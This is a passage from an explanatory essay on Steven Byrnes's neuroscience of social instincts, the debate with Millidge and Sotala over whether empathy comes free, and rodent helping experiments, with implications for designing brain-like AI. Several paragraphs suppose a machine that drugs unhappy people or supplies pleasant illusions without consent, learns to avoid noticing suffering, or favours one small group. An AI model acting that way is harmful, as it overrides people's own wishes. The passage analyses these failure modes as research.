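The same laboratory ruled out several other explanations in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026). Silencing the relay cut the average visual response of 115 neurons from 43.3 spikes a second to 0.8. Cells that normally fired when the monkey moved its eyes still did so, so the colliculus had not simply shut down. Moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct route from the eye, also evoked no response. Silencing the primary visual cortex reduced responses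 by 95% in a session where the affected part of the visual field covered the whole image.

Byrnes assigns the visual cortex to the learning subsystem. If the face detector depends on it, at least in adult primates, the detector isn't a purely inborn circuit working on raw data from the eye. The example of the mouse fleeing a bird of prey is also less useful as a guide to humans than it looks, because the vast majority of the retinal cells that send signals to the brain connect to the colliculus in mice, but only 5–10% do in primates.

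The colliculus may need very little from the cortex, though. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of the primary visual cortex from filters that respond to edges of various sizes and orientations. A classifier could pick out faces from the filters' output with about 80% accuracy, but it had to learn which combinations of edges indicate a face. In a brain, the genome or some other signal would have to provide that information. The model therefore makes the route from cortex to colliculus plausible but doesn't explain how a newborn could use it.

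The direct route may also matter mainly in infancy, and Katz and colleagues tested only adult monkeys. They suggest that signals from the eye might help to organise the developing colliculus, and note that monkeys with long-standing damage to the visual cortex do have visual responses there. An inborn face detector might therefore work for a few weeks, help to train the cortex and then become nearly redundant. Researchers hoping to copy it would have to look for it in newborns. Byrnes isn't certain that the detector is in the colliculus, and mentions a neighbouring nucleus as another candidate. None of this would affect detectors for voices and touch.

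### Learning to react to people who aren't there

Even a perfect face detector wouldn't explain the blush, because Xiu isn't in the room. To explain it, Byrnes proposes short-term predictors, learned circuits that anticipate an inborn reaction. Each predictor uses the current activity of the cortex to estimate how strongly a particular reaction is about to occur. The reaction itself then provides the training signal, and the error, equal to the actual reaction minus the predicted one, adjusts the predictor's connections.

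Each time a woman meets Xiu, her inborn detectors switch on the conspecific signal, which marks the presence of another person, and a predictor learns which patterns in her cortex accompany it. Soon, hearing Xiu's name is enough to activate the predictor. A predictor's output can also produce a reaction without the detectors, which is why people feel jumpy when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. This removes most of the symbol grounding problem, because the genome doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent Xiu. It only has to specify where the predictor's output goes and which reaction corrects it.

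Byrnes explains imprinting in geese with the same two parts. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother and trains a predictor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. Training then stops for good, and the predictor's output rewards the gosling for staying close to that object. The object is usually the mother, but goslings have imprinted on boots and boxes, and these mistakes are permanent because the predictor is no longer being trained.

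Byrnes places most of these predictors in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, and thinks the correcting signal probably arrives as dopamine. He is much less sure of these locations than of the mechanism. The mechanism also has an obvious weakness, because a predictor learns from whatever activity is in the cortex when the reaction occurs, relevant or not.

### Controlling what the predictors learn

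Suppose a man is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs across the floor. His brainstem detects it and his heart rate jumps. If a predictor learned from what he was thinking at that moment, he would become nervous about concerts. Byrnes's third ingredient, involuntary attention, prevents this. It takes the detector's output as input, turns the man's eyes and head towards the spider, and forces his cortex to represent what he sees. The daydream stops, so the predictor connects the fright with the spider.

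The steering subsystem also controls how fast the predictors learn. Byrnes proposes that a predictor for visible dangers learns only while the person is attending to what they see. During a daydream, the predictor still produces an output, so an imagined spider can cause a shiver, but the predictor's learning rate is zero. Repeatedly imagining spiders without being bitten would therefore not weaken the fear of real ones. The genome sets these conditions for learning, so the control needs no training. If attention moved too late or learning stayed on at the wrong time, the person would acquire irrelevant fears or lose useful ones.

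He suggests several chemical signals that might do this, most likely acetylcholine, but says he doesn't know the details. He also warns that shifts of attention lasting a fraction of a second are very hard to notice, even in hindsight. This makes the idea hard to refute by introspection. It also weakens one of his own arguments for the fourth ingredient, because that argument relies on noticing that pride in impressing a friend seems strongest exactly when one imagines the friend's reaction.

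### Reading another person's feelings

The conspecific signal indicates that the woman is thinking about somebody, but not what that person feels. Byrnes's fourth ingredient uses concepts she has learned from her own feelings. Her concept of stress normally has to match signals from her body, such as a racing heart. When she turns to look at her boss, Zoe, the conspecific signal briefly withdraws her attention from her body. Her feeling-related concepts no longer have to match her own state, so they come to match whatever else her cortex is representing. Involuntary attention has just directed her cortex to Zoe, so if Zoe looks strained, the concept of stress becomes active.

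A short-term predictor has already learned from the woman's own experience that the concept of stress goes with bodily arousal, so it now produces the same output for Zoe's stress. Because the conspecific signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat that output as information about someone else. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, although he thinks the name may be too grand. The sight of Zoe only has to call up the idea of stress effortlessly for a fraction of a second, without the woman imagining that she is Zoe.

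Zoe may also make the woman nervous, and her brain has to distinguish that nervousness from Zoe's feelings. Byrnes therefore proposes two predictors for arousal. One uses visual concepts and learns that meetings with Zoe are stressful for the woman herself. The other uses feeling-related concepts and learns only while she is attending to her own body. If the second predictor kept learning while she looked at other people, it would learn that their stress doesn't reliably raise her own heart rate, and would stop responding to it. If she kept attending to her own body while looking at Zoe, she would mistake her own nerves for Zoe's. Her reading will also be wrong whenever her cortex misjudges Zoe, for instance because Zoe hides her feelings well.

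According to Byrnes, only feelings can pass through this channel. The steering subsystem can use predictions about arousal, pain and body temperature because it has inborn signals for them, but it has none for a saxophone, so it can't use the information that Zoe is looking at one. From Jun's message, it could use the information that Xiu feels something pleasant when thinking of the woman. Further inborn circuits would determine whether that reading feels good or bad. A machine without bodily states like a person's would need its designers to supply a substitute for training this predictor.

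### Cells that respond to another rat's pain

Byrnes guesses that the predictor for other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) searched the anterior cingulate for emotional mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal has an emotional experience and when it witnesses another having one. They implanted recording probes in 17 rats and let each watch another rat receive electric shocks to the feet. In separate sessions, the observer felt a painful heat laser on its own paw or tail, or heard a tone it had learned to fear.

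The researchers could follow 84 cells through all the sessions. Of these, 59 responded more to another rat's shock than to a shock to a grid beside it. Twenty-eight of those 59 also responded to the observer's own pain from the laser, and 25 of the 28 did not respond to the frightening tone. A decoder trained on the cells' activity while the observer watched shocks could also estimate the intensity of the observer's own pain. When the researchers silenced the area in other rats, those rats froze less while watching shocks but just as much when they heard the tone.

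This is good evidence that the cingulate cortex uses a partly shared code for a rat's own pain and another's. Carrillo and colleagues caution that differences in arousal or salience might explain some of the selectivity. *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons* (Lee and Ko, 2026) shows that cells in the same area of the mouse brain respond differently to pain and itch, so the code can be more specific than a general signal that something is unpleasant. Lee and Ko tested only the mouse's own sensations. *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* (Ramesh, Nair and colleagues, 2025) begins to examine how a part of the thalamus contributes to cingulate activity while a mouse watches another in distress.

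All the observers in Carrillo's experiment had received shocks two to three weeks earlier, because rats need that experience to show much distress at another rat's shocks. Byrnes's account predicts this, since his predictor has to learn from the animal's own feelings. But a rat that squeaked when it was shocked could also have learned that squeaks go with pain, and would then freeze at another rat's squeak without representing that rat's feelings. Byrnes accepts that an inborn liking for happy squeaks might similarly be enough to explain experiments in which rats help each other. The recordings therefore support the shared concepts that his fourth ingredient needs, but not the brief withdrawal of attention or the control over learning that he adds to them.

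### Whether empathy comes free

Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks that much of this machinery is unnecessary. He argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that evolution did not have to design basic empathy, because it follows from the way mammals learn. Inborn rewards are few and simple, and an animal can't experience the reward for every situation its cortex can represent. Its brain therefore learns a reward model, which estimates the value of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones. Because being hurt and seeing someone else hurt have a lot in common, the reward model treats the sight of another's pain as bad, even though the underlying rewards are purely selfish.

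An animal could avoid this only by keeping entirely separate concepts for itself and others, which Millidge argues would be wasteful because it would require at least twice the storage and twice the experience. He predicts that empathy weakens gradually as the other individual becomes less similar, and cites evidence that people empathise less with more distantly related species. He also expects some empathy in nearly all mammals. For example, rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock.

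Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike and people eat both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta, because anyone who has tasted both has learned to value them separately. Eating tofu and watching Ahmed eat it are also easy to tell apart, and only eating it produces a taste. Each time the reward model predicts pleasure from watching and none follows, the error corrects the model.

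For example, suppose a child's reward model adds one value for "someone is eating chocolate" to another for who is eating it. The child's own chocolate is worth 1, and at first half of that value comes from the eating and half from "it's me". The model therefore predicts a reward of 0.5 when the child watches a friend eat chocolate, but the child tastes nothing. If each such experience removes a tenth of the remaining error, the predicted reward falls below 0.01 after 40 experiences. The child can still use a single concept of eating chocolate for both cases, because a negative value for "it's someone else" cancels the value of the eating. Millidge's point about storage is therefore a good reason to expect shared concepts, but not shared rewards.

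Byrnes accepts the shared concepts, and his fourth ingredient depends on them. He also accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. But he claims that experience would soon remove the pleasure unless the brain had a mechanism to protect it. Since adults do respond to each other's feelings, he concludes that such a mechanism exists.

In a discussion under his essay, Millidge replied that a good deal of empathy does wear off. People who often see suffering become less sensitive to it, and few adults taste chocolate when they watch someone eat it. Where empathy lasts, he thinks the brain probably has something that uses the signal, perhaps by checking whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This brings him much closer to Byrnes. Both now have a shared concept that arises on its own and extra circuitry that uses it, and they disagree mainly about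 how much circuitry there is. On Millidge's view, a brain-like machine would start with a weak tendency to care that its designers could strengthen, whereas Byrnes's view implies that the tendency would disappear early in training unless they had also copied the detectors and the control over attention and learning.

The evidence on unlearning is mixed. In Carrillo's rats, cingulate responses to another rat's shocks were weaker in the last five trials than in the first five. Responses to the feared tone also weakened, but responses to the rat's own pain did not. Ordinary error correction would produce this pattern, since the observer felt no pain after either the tone or the other rat's shock. But the responses did not vanish, and a rat may pay less attention to something it has seen several times. Millidge also cites a brain-imaging study in which Israeli and Palestinian adolescents showed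 an initial burst of empathy towards both sides, and only afterwards suppressed it towards the other side. If the first burst is empathy, more than a decade of experience had not removed it, which suggests that something protects it.

A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that ordinary life might provide the protection. Young social animals depend on others, so another's happiness often predicts something good for them, and being kind continues to benefit them in most settings. Byrnes answered that people quickly drop childhood habits once their circumstances change, and that adolescents are notorious for neglecting their parents' feelings even while they still depend on them. His answer is a stronger objection to the idea of a fixed childhood habit than to the reader's actual claim that kindness keeps benefiting the person who shows it. But if the reader is right, concern for others is a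 learned strategy and might not survive in a machine powerful enough to do without anyone's goodwill.

### Wanting other people to get what they want

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, also thinks most of the machinery already exists, but he gives a different reason. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), he argues that people constantly simulate one another in order to cooperate. Two people carrying a table usually work out who should take which end without speaking, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Shoppers behave properly in a grocery store partly because they can imagine how others would react if they didn't. Sotala proposes that love and kindness need only one more component, one that makes it rewarding when the simulated person gets what they want.

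For example, he has a friend who collects dolls. He isn't interested in dolls, but he likes the thought of her getting a new one, and he would want to know if she lost interest in them. Evolution may have given people complicated rules about when to feel this way and when to feel envy or fear, but he thinks the underlying motive is simple. So a system that understands what people want already has most of what it needs to care about them.

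The extra component raises the symbol grounding problem again, because Sotala doesn't explain how an inborn reward could find, among everything a brain has learned, the part that represents a friend getting what she wants. Byrnes's account suggests one possible answer. Sotala predicts in his simulation that his friend will enjoy the doll, and enjoyment is a feeling the steering subsystem could read. If that is how it works, the drive responds to how pleased people seem, and satisfying their preferences is a by-product. Pleasing people and satisfying their preferences can conflict, as when somebody wants an honest answer that will upset them.

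Sotala also recognises that people may find it easy to simulate each other because their minds are alike, and that a machine's mind would be less like ours. He replies that many autistic people learn to understand others through explicit reasoning, sometimes better than people who rely on intuition. This shows that understanding others doesn't require a similar mind, but it leaves open whether the reward does. He also worries that a machine might attach itself to the preferences of one person or a small group and ignore everyone else's.

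### Observations that would decide between them

One good test would be to let rats watch another rat's distress over many days, with no consequences for themselves. Simple error correction predicts that the cingulate response will shrink towards nothing, while Byrnes's account predicts that it will last. Researchers would need to check that the rats were still paying attention, because Byrnes thinks people who stop wincing at violence have mostly learned to direct their attention elsewhere. A more direct test would be to record the signal that corrects the predictors. If Byrnes is right, this signal should be absent or have no effect while an animal attends to another's feelings, even when the prediction is wrong for the animal itself.

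If researchers found the conspecific signal, they could disable it, much as Kappel and colleagues destroyed part of the zebrafish circuit. Byrnes would expect the animal to still recognise pain in others but no longer respond to it emotionally. Under Millidge's simplest version, nothing would change, because the cortex would still represent the animal's own pain and the pain of others in similar ways. The attention claim can be tested in people. If it is right, the cortex should respond less to signals from the viewer's own body, such as the heartbeat, for a fraction of a second when a face appears.

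Psychopathy might also help decide between Byrnes and Millidge. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence, but Millidge doubts that there are many such people. Psychopaths often have blunted emotions generally and learn poorly from punishment, as one would expect if their reward models were faulty. Finding a substantial group of people who learned normally from their own rewards and punishments but felt nothing for anyone else would be strong evidence against Millidge's view.

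Researchers could test the central disagreement without neuroscience by training an artificial learner. They would give it selfish rewards and a learned reward model, and place it among similar agents whose successes and injuries did not affect its rewards. Both Millidge and Byrnes expect the learner to develop concepts that apply equally to itself and to others. Byrnes expects that, after long training, it would be indifferent to what happens to the other agents.

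## Compassion and its reversal into spite

Suppose a woman hears that a colleague has missed a promotion. The news upsets her if he is a friend, but she may enjoy it if he took the credit for her work last year. She understands his disappointment equally well in both cases, so understanding another person's feelings can't by itself explain why she cares about them. Something else must be able to turn the same understanding into either a reward or a punishment for her.

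In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that a single inborn circuit in the steering subsystem, which he calls the compassion/spite circuit, produces both compassion and spite. He describes the proposal as speculative and expects it to be oversimplified at best.

### How the circuit would work

The circuit takes in a short-term predictor's estimate of how pleased or displeased a woman's colleague seems. The conspecific signal works as a gate, because when it is off, the predictor's output concerns only the woman's own feelings.

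A friend-or-enemy setting then determines whether his displeasure feels bad or good to her. How strongly she feels it depends on her bodily arousal, which reflects how much is at stake. Her arousal jumps for a fraction of a second when she notices him. Byrnes says he feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more to his boss's feelings because encounters with his boss matter more to him.

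Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram. The following formula is a simplification made for illustration:

reward = gate × friend setting × arousal × perceived feeling

The gate is either 0 or 1, and arousal runs from 0 to 1. The friend setting runs from −1 for a hated enemy to +1 for a close friend, and the perceived feeling from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Gate | Friend setting | Arousal | Perceived feeling | Reward |
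|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend suffers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.24 |
| The same person, now an enemy, suffers | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | +0.24 |
| An unimportant friend suffers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.048 |
| Someone not seen as a person suffers | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

A person finds a friend's suffering punishing, so they learn to want it to stop. They find an enemy's suffering rewarding, and by the same logic would find the enemy's happiness punishing. On this account, the same circuit produces both compassion and spite, so engineers could not remove spite just by leaving out a circuit.

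Byrnes points out that the formula is too simple in at least one respect. He thinks very high arousal can feel bad on its own, as when someone is overwhelmed, and multiplication can't produce that. He also suspects that the friend setting is two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as with hunger and fullness, and guesses that they are in the medial hypothalamus. For arousal, he points to the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem whose activity can rise and fall within half a second.

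The circuit also works when the other person is absent, because short-term predictors can set it off. For example, news of a friend's illness can hurt even if the friend lives abroad.

In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes names the circuit's outputs. Sympathy Reward covers pleasure at a friend's happiness and displeasure at a friend's suffering, and Schadenfreude Reward reverses these responses for enemies. When the other person is thinking about oneself, the circuit produces Approval Reward if that person is a friend and Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights, if that person is an enemy.

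### How someone becomes a friend or an enemy

Byrnes says little about how the brain calculates the friend setting, but expects many inborn circuits to contribute. One of them might respond to liking. If a stranger gives a hungry traveller some soup, the traveller feels good while thinking about the stranger, and this moves the setting towards "friend". The traveller could come to like people for any reason a cortex can learn, so the setting would favour whoever tends to make life better. At the other extreme, a very negative setting would call for attacking the person at once.

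This gap is serious because the setting determines whether the machine wants people to be happy or miserable. Engineers who copied the rest of the circuit perfectly would still not know which they would get.

A reader of *Social drives 1* raised cases that don't seem to fit. A soldier can pity a wounded enemy, although the formula predicts pleasure, and a person can envy a friend who wins an award. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy setting depends on which aspect of someone we are attending to, and can flip within a second or two. Someone who calls Genghis Khan a mass killer and then a talented leader may treat him as an enemy in the first half of the sentence and a friend in the second. Byrnes thinks envy is frustration at seeing something one badly wants and can't have, rather than a social drive. That frustration may then make the person see the lucky friend more as an enemy.

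The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts as he went, and suggested a test. Experimenters would record activity in a volunteer's cheek and brow muscles while directing attention alternately to a rival's admirable and blameworthy qualities. If the setting flips, signs of warmth and hostility should alternate and rarely appear together. Byrnes doubted that the result would convince anyone, because nobody knows how facial muscles relate to the signals he proposes. He also called much of his reply early brainstorming and acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact. That risk is considerable, because a setting that flips so easily can be made to fit almost any reaction, at least until someone finds the neurons and can measure it independently.

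### Rats that free trapped companions

The best animal evidence for something like a friend setting comes from Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*. They put a male white Sprague-Dawley rat in an arena with another male trapped in a clear tube, whose door was designed to open only from the outside. Each pair had an hour together every day for 12 days. If the free rat hadn't opened the door after 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway. The researchers counted a rat as an opener if it opened the door on two consecutive days and at least three times in all.

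Six of 8 rats became openers for a cagemate, and 10 of 12 did so for strangers of their own strain, although they met a different stranger every day. But only 4 of 16 became openers for strangers of the black-and-white Long-Evans strain. After living with a Long-Evans rat for two weeks, 5 of 7 rats freed that cagemate, and 8 of 12 in another group freed Long-Evans strangers.

In another experiment, Long-Evans mothers raised newborn Sprague-Dawley pups. As adults, 5 of 8 of these rats freed Long-Evans strangers, but only 1 of 8 freed strangers of their own strain. That one rat had briefly lived with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened. Rats apparently learn which strain to help and have no inborn preference for their own. They extend what they learn from one companion to others that resemble it, much as a short-term predictor would.

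*In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, suggests that the pattern is less uniform than this experiment implies. It reports that four of seven studies found an effect of strain or familiarity on helping. In one study it covers, adolescent rats shared as much with outsiders as with their own group, so any bias may appear only in adulthood.

None of this shows that a rat represents how its companion feels. The inborn liking for happy squeaks that Byrnes allows for might be enough to explain the helping. Rats could also be helping to stop distress cries. *Why help others?*, a review of rodent and early childhood research, reports that they will press a bar to stop a recording of such cries. Cries alone can't explain whom the rats helped, because Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues recorded similar numbers of alarm calls with familiar and unfamiliar strains, but cries combined with a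 familiar smell could. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learned friend setting controls the response to distress, but a reaction to squeaks would explain the results as well as the reading of feelings that Byrnes proposes.

A later result makes the simplest version of the squeak explanation less likely. Cox, Kearns and colleagues (2022), in *The role of the anterior insula during targeted helping behavior*, suppressed activity in the helpers' anterior insula, an area of cortex that combines bodily and emotional signals. The treated rats helped less, and their companions made more distress calls. If the calls acted directly on an inborn circuit below the cortex, more calls should have led to more help. The insula may represent the other rat's distress, or it may only be needed to keep the helper motivated.

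Researchers also disagree about whether the rats are trying to help, because a rat that opens the door also gets company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) found in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* that rats opened the door faster and more often when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty, which either motive would explain. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that the rats want to end the other's distress, and that their own earlier work ruled out the wish for company. In an article from Stanford's neuroscience institute, Ben-Ami Bartal says the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, responds only to the rats that get rescued. She suggests that empathy may not be the main predictor of helping. This fits a circuit in which detecting distress and caring about it are separate steps.

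### Food for a partner

Distress cries are less of a problem in experiments where a rat can give another rat food. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues in which rats helped others by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task* (Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues, 2015) used a similar design. Both arms gave the choosing rat food, but one also delivered food to the compartment next door. When that compartment held another rat, the choosers picked that arm more often than chance. In a control condition, a toy replaced the other rat, to check whether the choosers simply liked seeing food arrive.

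These choices are flexible, because the rat has to learn which arm benefits its partner. But the rat gives up nothing by making them, and the sounds of a contented partner could be enough of a reward. Evidence that rats will give something up to help another rat is mixed. *Why help others?* describes experiments in which most rats freed a trapped cagemate before taking food from another container. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* (Wan, Kirkman and colleagues, 2021) tested this more systematically by giving rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. The rats worked for both, but the researchers found no altruistic sharing.

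Byrnes looked for evidence on whether rats feel spite and found none for or against it. Rats threaten and attack, but a fixed attack posture doesn't show that an animal wants a rival to suffer. The mice that learned to seek out fights show only that fighting can be rewarding. A better test would give a rat a lever that takes food away from a rat it has fought, while keeping the two from touching. If rats pressed it against a past opponent but not a neutral stranger, the case for a circuit that reverses its sign would be much stronger. If they never did, compassion and spite might have separate origins, or spite might have evolved only in some species.

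### Comforting and reviving in mice

Mice groom stressed companions. Weizhe Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, has traced part of this behaviour to the medial preoptic area, the front part of the hypothalamus that contains the parenting cells. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* reports the results, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When the researchers silenced neurons that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted adults less.

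The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*, adds that neurons active during comforting are also needed for grooming pups, and that the neurons active in the two behaviours partly overlap. Both behaviours are associated with dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, through a pathway from the hypothalamus to the dopamine system.

This fits Byrnes's guess that the conspecific signal is in the medial preoptic area, and his expectation that social drives produce reward. But Hong's team suggests that comforting other adults developed out of caring for offspring, which differs from the idea that a circuit reverses its sign for enemies. The area that triggers attacks is elsewhere in the hypothalamus. Compassion might therefore be parental care extended to adults, and hostility might suppress it from outside the parental-care circuit, as pheromone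 signals suppress parental care in male mice that attack pups.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, examined what a mouse gains from comforting another. They injected a mouse in the back of the neck with melittin, a painful component of bee venom, and returned it to a cagemate. The cagemate groomed the injected mouse and licked the injection site. The cagemate did less of both when the researchers added a local anaesthetic to the injection, so it was responding to the pain or its effects, not simply to the injection.

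Mice that could only watch their companion through a transparent divider had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood than mice that could touch their companion. A drug that blocks part of the stress response reduced the grooming. Geng and colleagues conclude that the observer comes to share its companion's stress, and that this motivates care, which relieves both animals.

Researchers traced the grooming of companions in pain to a route from the hypothalamus through the central amygdala to the dopamine system. Stimulating the last part of this route made mice groom even companions that were not in pain, and mice preferred a chamber where they received the stimulation. This looks a lot like Sympathy Reward, since another's pain feels bad and doing something about it feels better. However, a cry or a smell could also make a mouse stressed without the mouse recognizing what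 its companion feels. Stimulating neurons in the central amygdala also made mice lick rhythmically with no companion present, which is another sign that part of the amygdala may be inborn.

The licking is more informative than the grooming because it is aimed at a particular injury. In *Cortical regulation of helping behaviour towards others in pain*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex distinguishes another mouse's pain from general stress, and that changing this activity increases or decreases the licking. Byrnes places his predictor for other people's feelings in or near this area. The result supports the idea that mice represent another's pain fairly specifically, though the sight or smell of a wound could still help guide the licking.

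Some grooming has an even simpler trigger, which is just dirty fur. In the 2024 paper *Uncovering hidden prosocial behaviors underlying aggression motivation in mice and young children*, mice that had lost their sense of smell groomed intruders more when experimenters smeared the intruders with glue, and they preferred to groom the sticky side.

In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Sun, Wu and Hong found that mice groom an unresponsive partner intensely around the face and mouth, which speeds its recovery. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, mice pulled out the tongue of an anaesthetised cagemate, which woke it faster by stimulating a nerve pathway from the tongue to the locus coeruleus. The helper doesn't need to understand these effects for its behaviour to be useful.

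Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, criticised a related study that described the behaviour as reviving. The experimenters had laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, a position mice rarely adopt. The subjects treated both the same way but paid little attention to a "sleeping" mouse, apparently also anaesthetised, that lay on its belly. Arakawa suggests that an exposed, open mouth may be enough to trigger ordinary grooming and debris removal.

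Another reason reviving is poor evidence for Byrnes's circuit is that an anaesthetised mouse shows no pleasure or displeasure for the observer to read. The observer may be responding to its own distress, and a researcher on another study of the behaviour told PsyPost that helping might come more from self-preservation than from pure altruism.

Mice can help flexibly, too. In *Mediodorsal thalamus-projecting anterior cingulate cortex neurons modulate helping behavior in mice*, Song, Wang and colleagues gave mice a lever they preferred, then made it shock another mouse. The mice could prevent the shocks by switching to a different lever. An inborn reaction like grooming can't explain this helping, because the mice must learn what each lever does. Ordinary reward learning can explain it if mice simply find another mouse's squeal unpleasant.

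*Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (Sun, Hong and Wu, 2026), also from Hong's laboratory, tested whether being comforted makes a mouse more comforting. After a stressful restraint, male mice either had free contact with a partner or met it through a wire mesh. The 24 that had contact later groomed a different stressed partner more than the 20 behind the mesh did. They groomed this new partner about as much as mice in another experiment groomed their original helper. Being comforted therefore seems to have made the mice more responsive to stressed companions generally, because if it had only marked the helper as a friend, the helper should have been groomed most.

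To rule out the squeak, an experiment would have to use a cue whose meaning a rat can learn only from its own experience. Each rat might first learn that one of two silent, sealed boxes is painful to be in. It would then choose which box a companion enters, without being able to hear or smell the companion afterwards. If rats spared familiar companions but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain, and didn't care which box an empty cage went into, they would probably be using knowledge of their own pain to predict another's. None of the experiments above isolates that ability.

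### How sympathy fails

Someone can escape the displeasure of another's suffering by moving away instead of helping. *Why help others?* reports that rats take longer to help when they can escape to another room. *Social Avoidance of Mice in Pain in Naturalistic Conditions* (Le Moëne and Larsson, 2024) describes mice in more natural surroundings avoiding companions in pain. Most helping experiments put two animals in a small box, where it is difficult for them to avoid each other.

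Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward also gives people a motive to look away from suffering. A man who passes someone sleeping in a doorway feels bad, crosses the street and feels better, so he has been rewarded for not looking. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend than that people look away. He thinks the explanation includes the desire for approval, love, an interest in being around people, and anxiety, which forces attention back to whatever is worrying. If he is right, a machine with Sympathy Reward and none of the other drives might learn mainly to avoid finding out how people are feeling.

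It could also keep paying attention to the suffering but interpret it differently, through any term in the formula. A slave owner may stop seeing slaves as people with feelings, which closes the gate. He may come to believe that they are dangerous, which makes their suffering satisfying, or that they don't matter, which lowers his arousal. Or he may come to believe that they are content, so he perceives no displeasure. Byrnes expects people to drift into such beliefs without deciding to, because less painful beliefs are rewarded. Sympathy itself would then encourage dehumanisation, even though dehumanisation is also a failure of sympathy.

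The gate can also open for things that have no feelings. People worry about teddy bears, and Byrnes puts the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the chatbot LaMDA in the same category. He leaves the question open for insects, since people disagree about whether they can suffer. Engineers could reduce concern for objects by making the gate harder to open, but they would risk excluding beings that do suffer. They could not choose the right threshold from neuroscience alone, because the circuit contains no information about which beings deserve concern.

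Even with a person the machine recognises as a friend, Sympathy Reward responds to how pleased that person seems, not to what they want. It therefore favours slipping a happiness drug into an unhappy person's drink, or putting them in a device that supplies a pleasant illusion, whether or not they agree. Byrnes mentions lobotomies as a historical example of the same impulse. He thinks the desire for approval usually prevents such acts, so an engineer who installed sympathy without that desire would leave out the main restraint. The machine might also give people what it would enjoy in their place, or be manipulated by anyone who convincingly fakes unhappiness.

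Sympathy also affects how people judge each other. Byrnes uses it to explain why someone who partly solves a problem often gets more blame than people who ignored it. If Alice meets a suffering friend of ours, we can tell how much she cares by whether she drops everything to help. If she helps a little and calmly leaves, she seems not to care, while someone who never met our friend hasn't shown whether they care. Showing anguish can therefore get a person more credit than giving useful but limited help.

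### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what other people feel is a bad guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one person at a time, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to ourselves, and leaves out everyone else. In an experiment he discusses, people who were asked to imagine the feelings of a sick girl became more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Empathy with victims can also make people eager to hurt whoever they hold responsible. Bloom recommends what he calls rational compassion, a concern for people's welfare guided by reasoning about the benefits and harms of an action.

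The compassion/spite circuit would have every bias on Bloom's list. The friend setting favours one's own group, and the formula has no term for the number of people affected. Suppose a photograph of one flood victim produces the −0.24 from the table. A report that 1,000 people have drowned, without showing a face, might raise arousal only to 0.05, giving −0.024, so the larger disaster would feel a tenth as bad. According to Byrnes, this numbness occurs because a news report about distant people is several steps removed from the cues that trigger the inborn circuit.

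Byrnes agrees with most of Bloom's practical advice, and adds that acting on a strong urge to help one person now can harm someone else, or the same person later. He disagrees about where rational compassion comes from. He thinks the principle that nobody should have to suffer seems right to people largely because thinking about it triggers Sympathy Reward, and partly because they want approval. Reasoning can extend that concern to strangers and account for how many people are affected, but it needs some concern to start with.

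Studies of psychopaths and extreme altruists offer Byrnes some support. In *Psychopathy to Altruism*, Sonne and Gash (2018) review evidence that emotional processing is profoundly muted in psychopaths and significantly enhanced in people who take extreme measures to help others. Extreme altruists would have no obvious reason to feel more if feelings contributed nothing to rational compassion. The comparison can't establish whether the emotional differences or the differences in behavior came first, though, since Sonne and Gash also think that experience and training change how selfish or selfless a person is.

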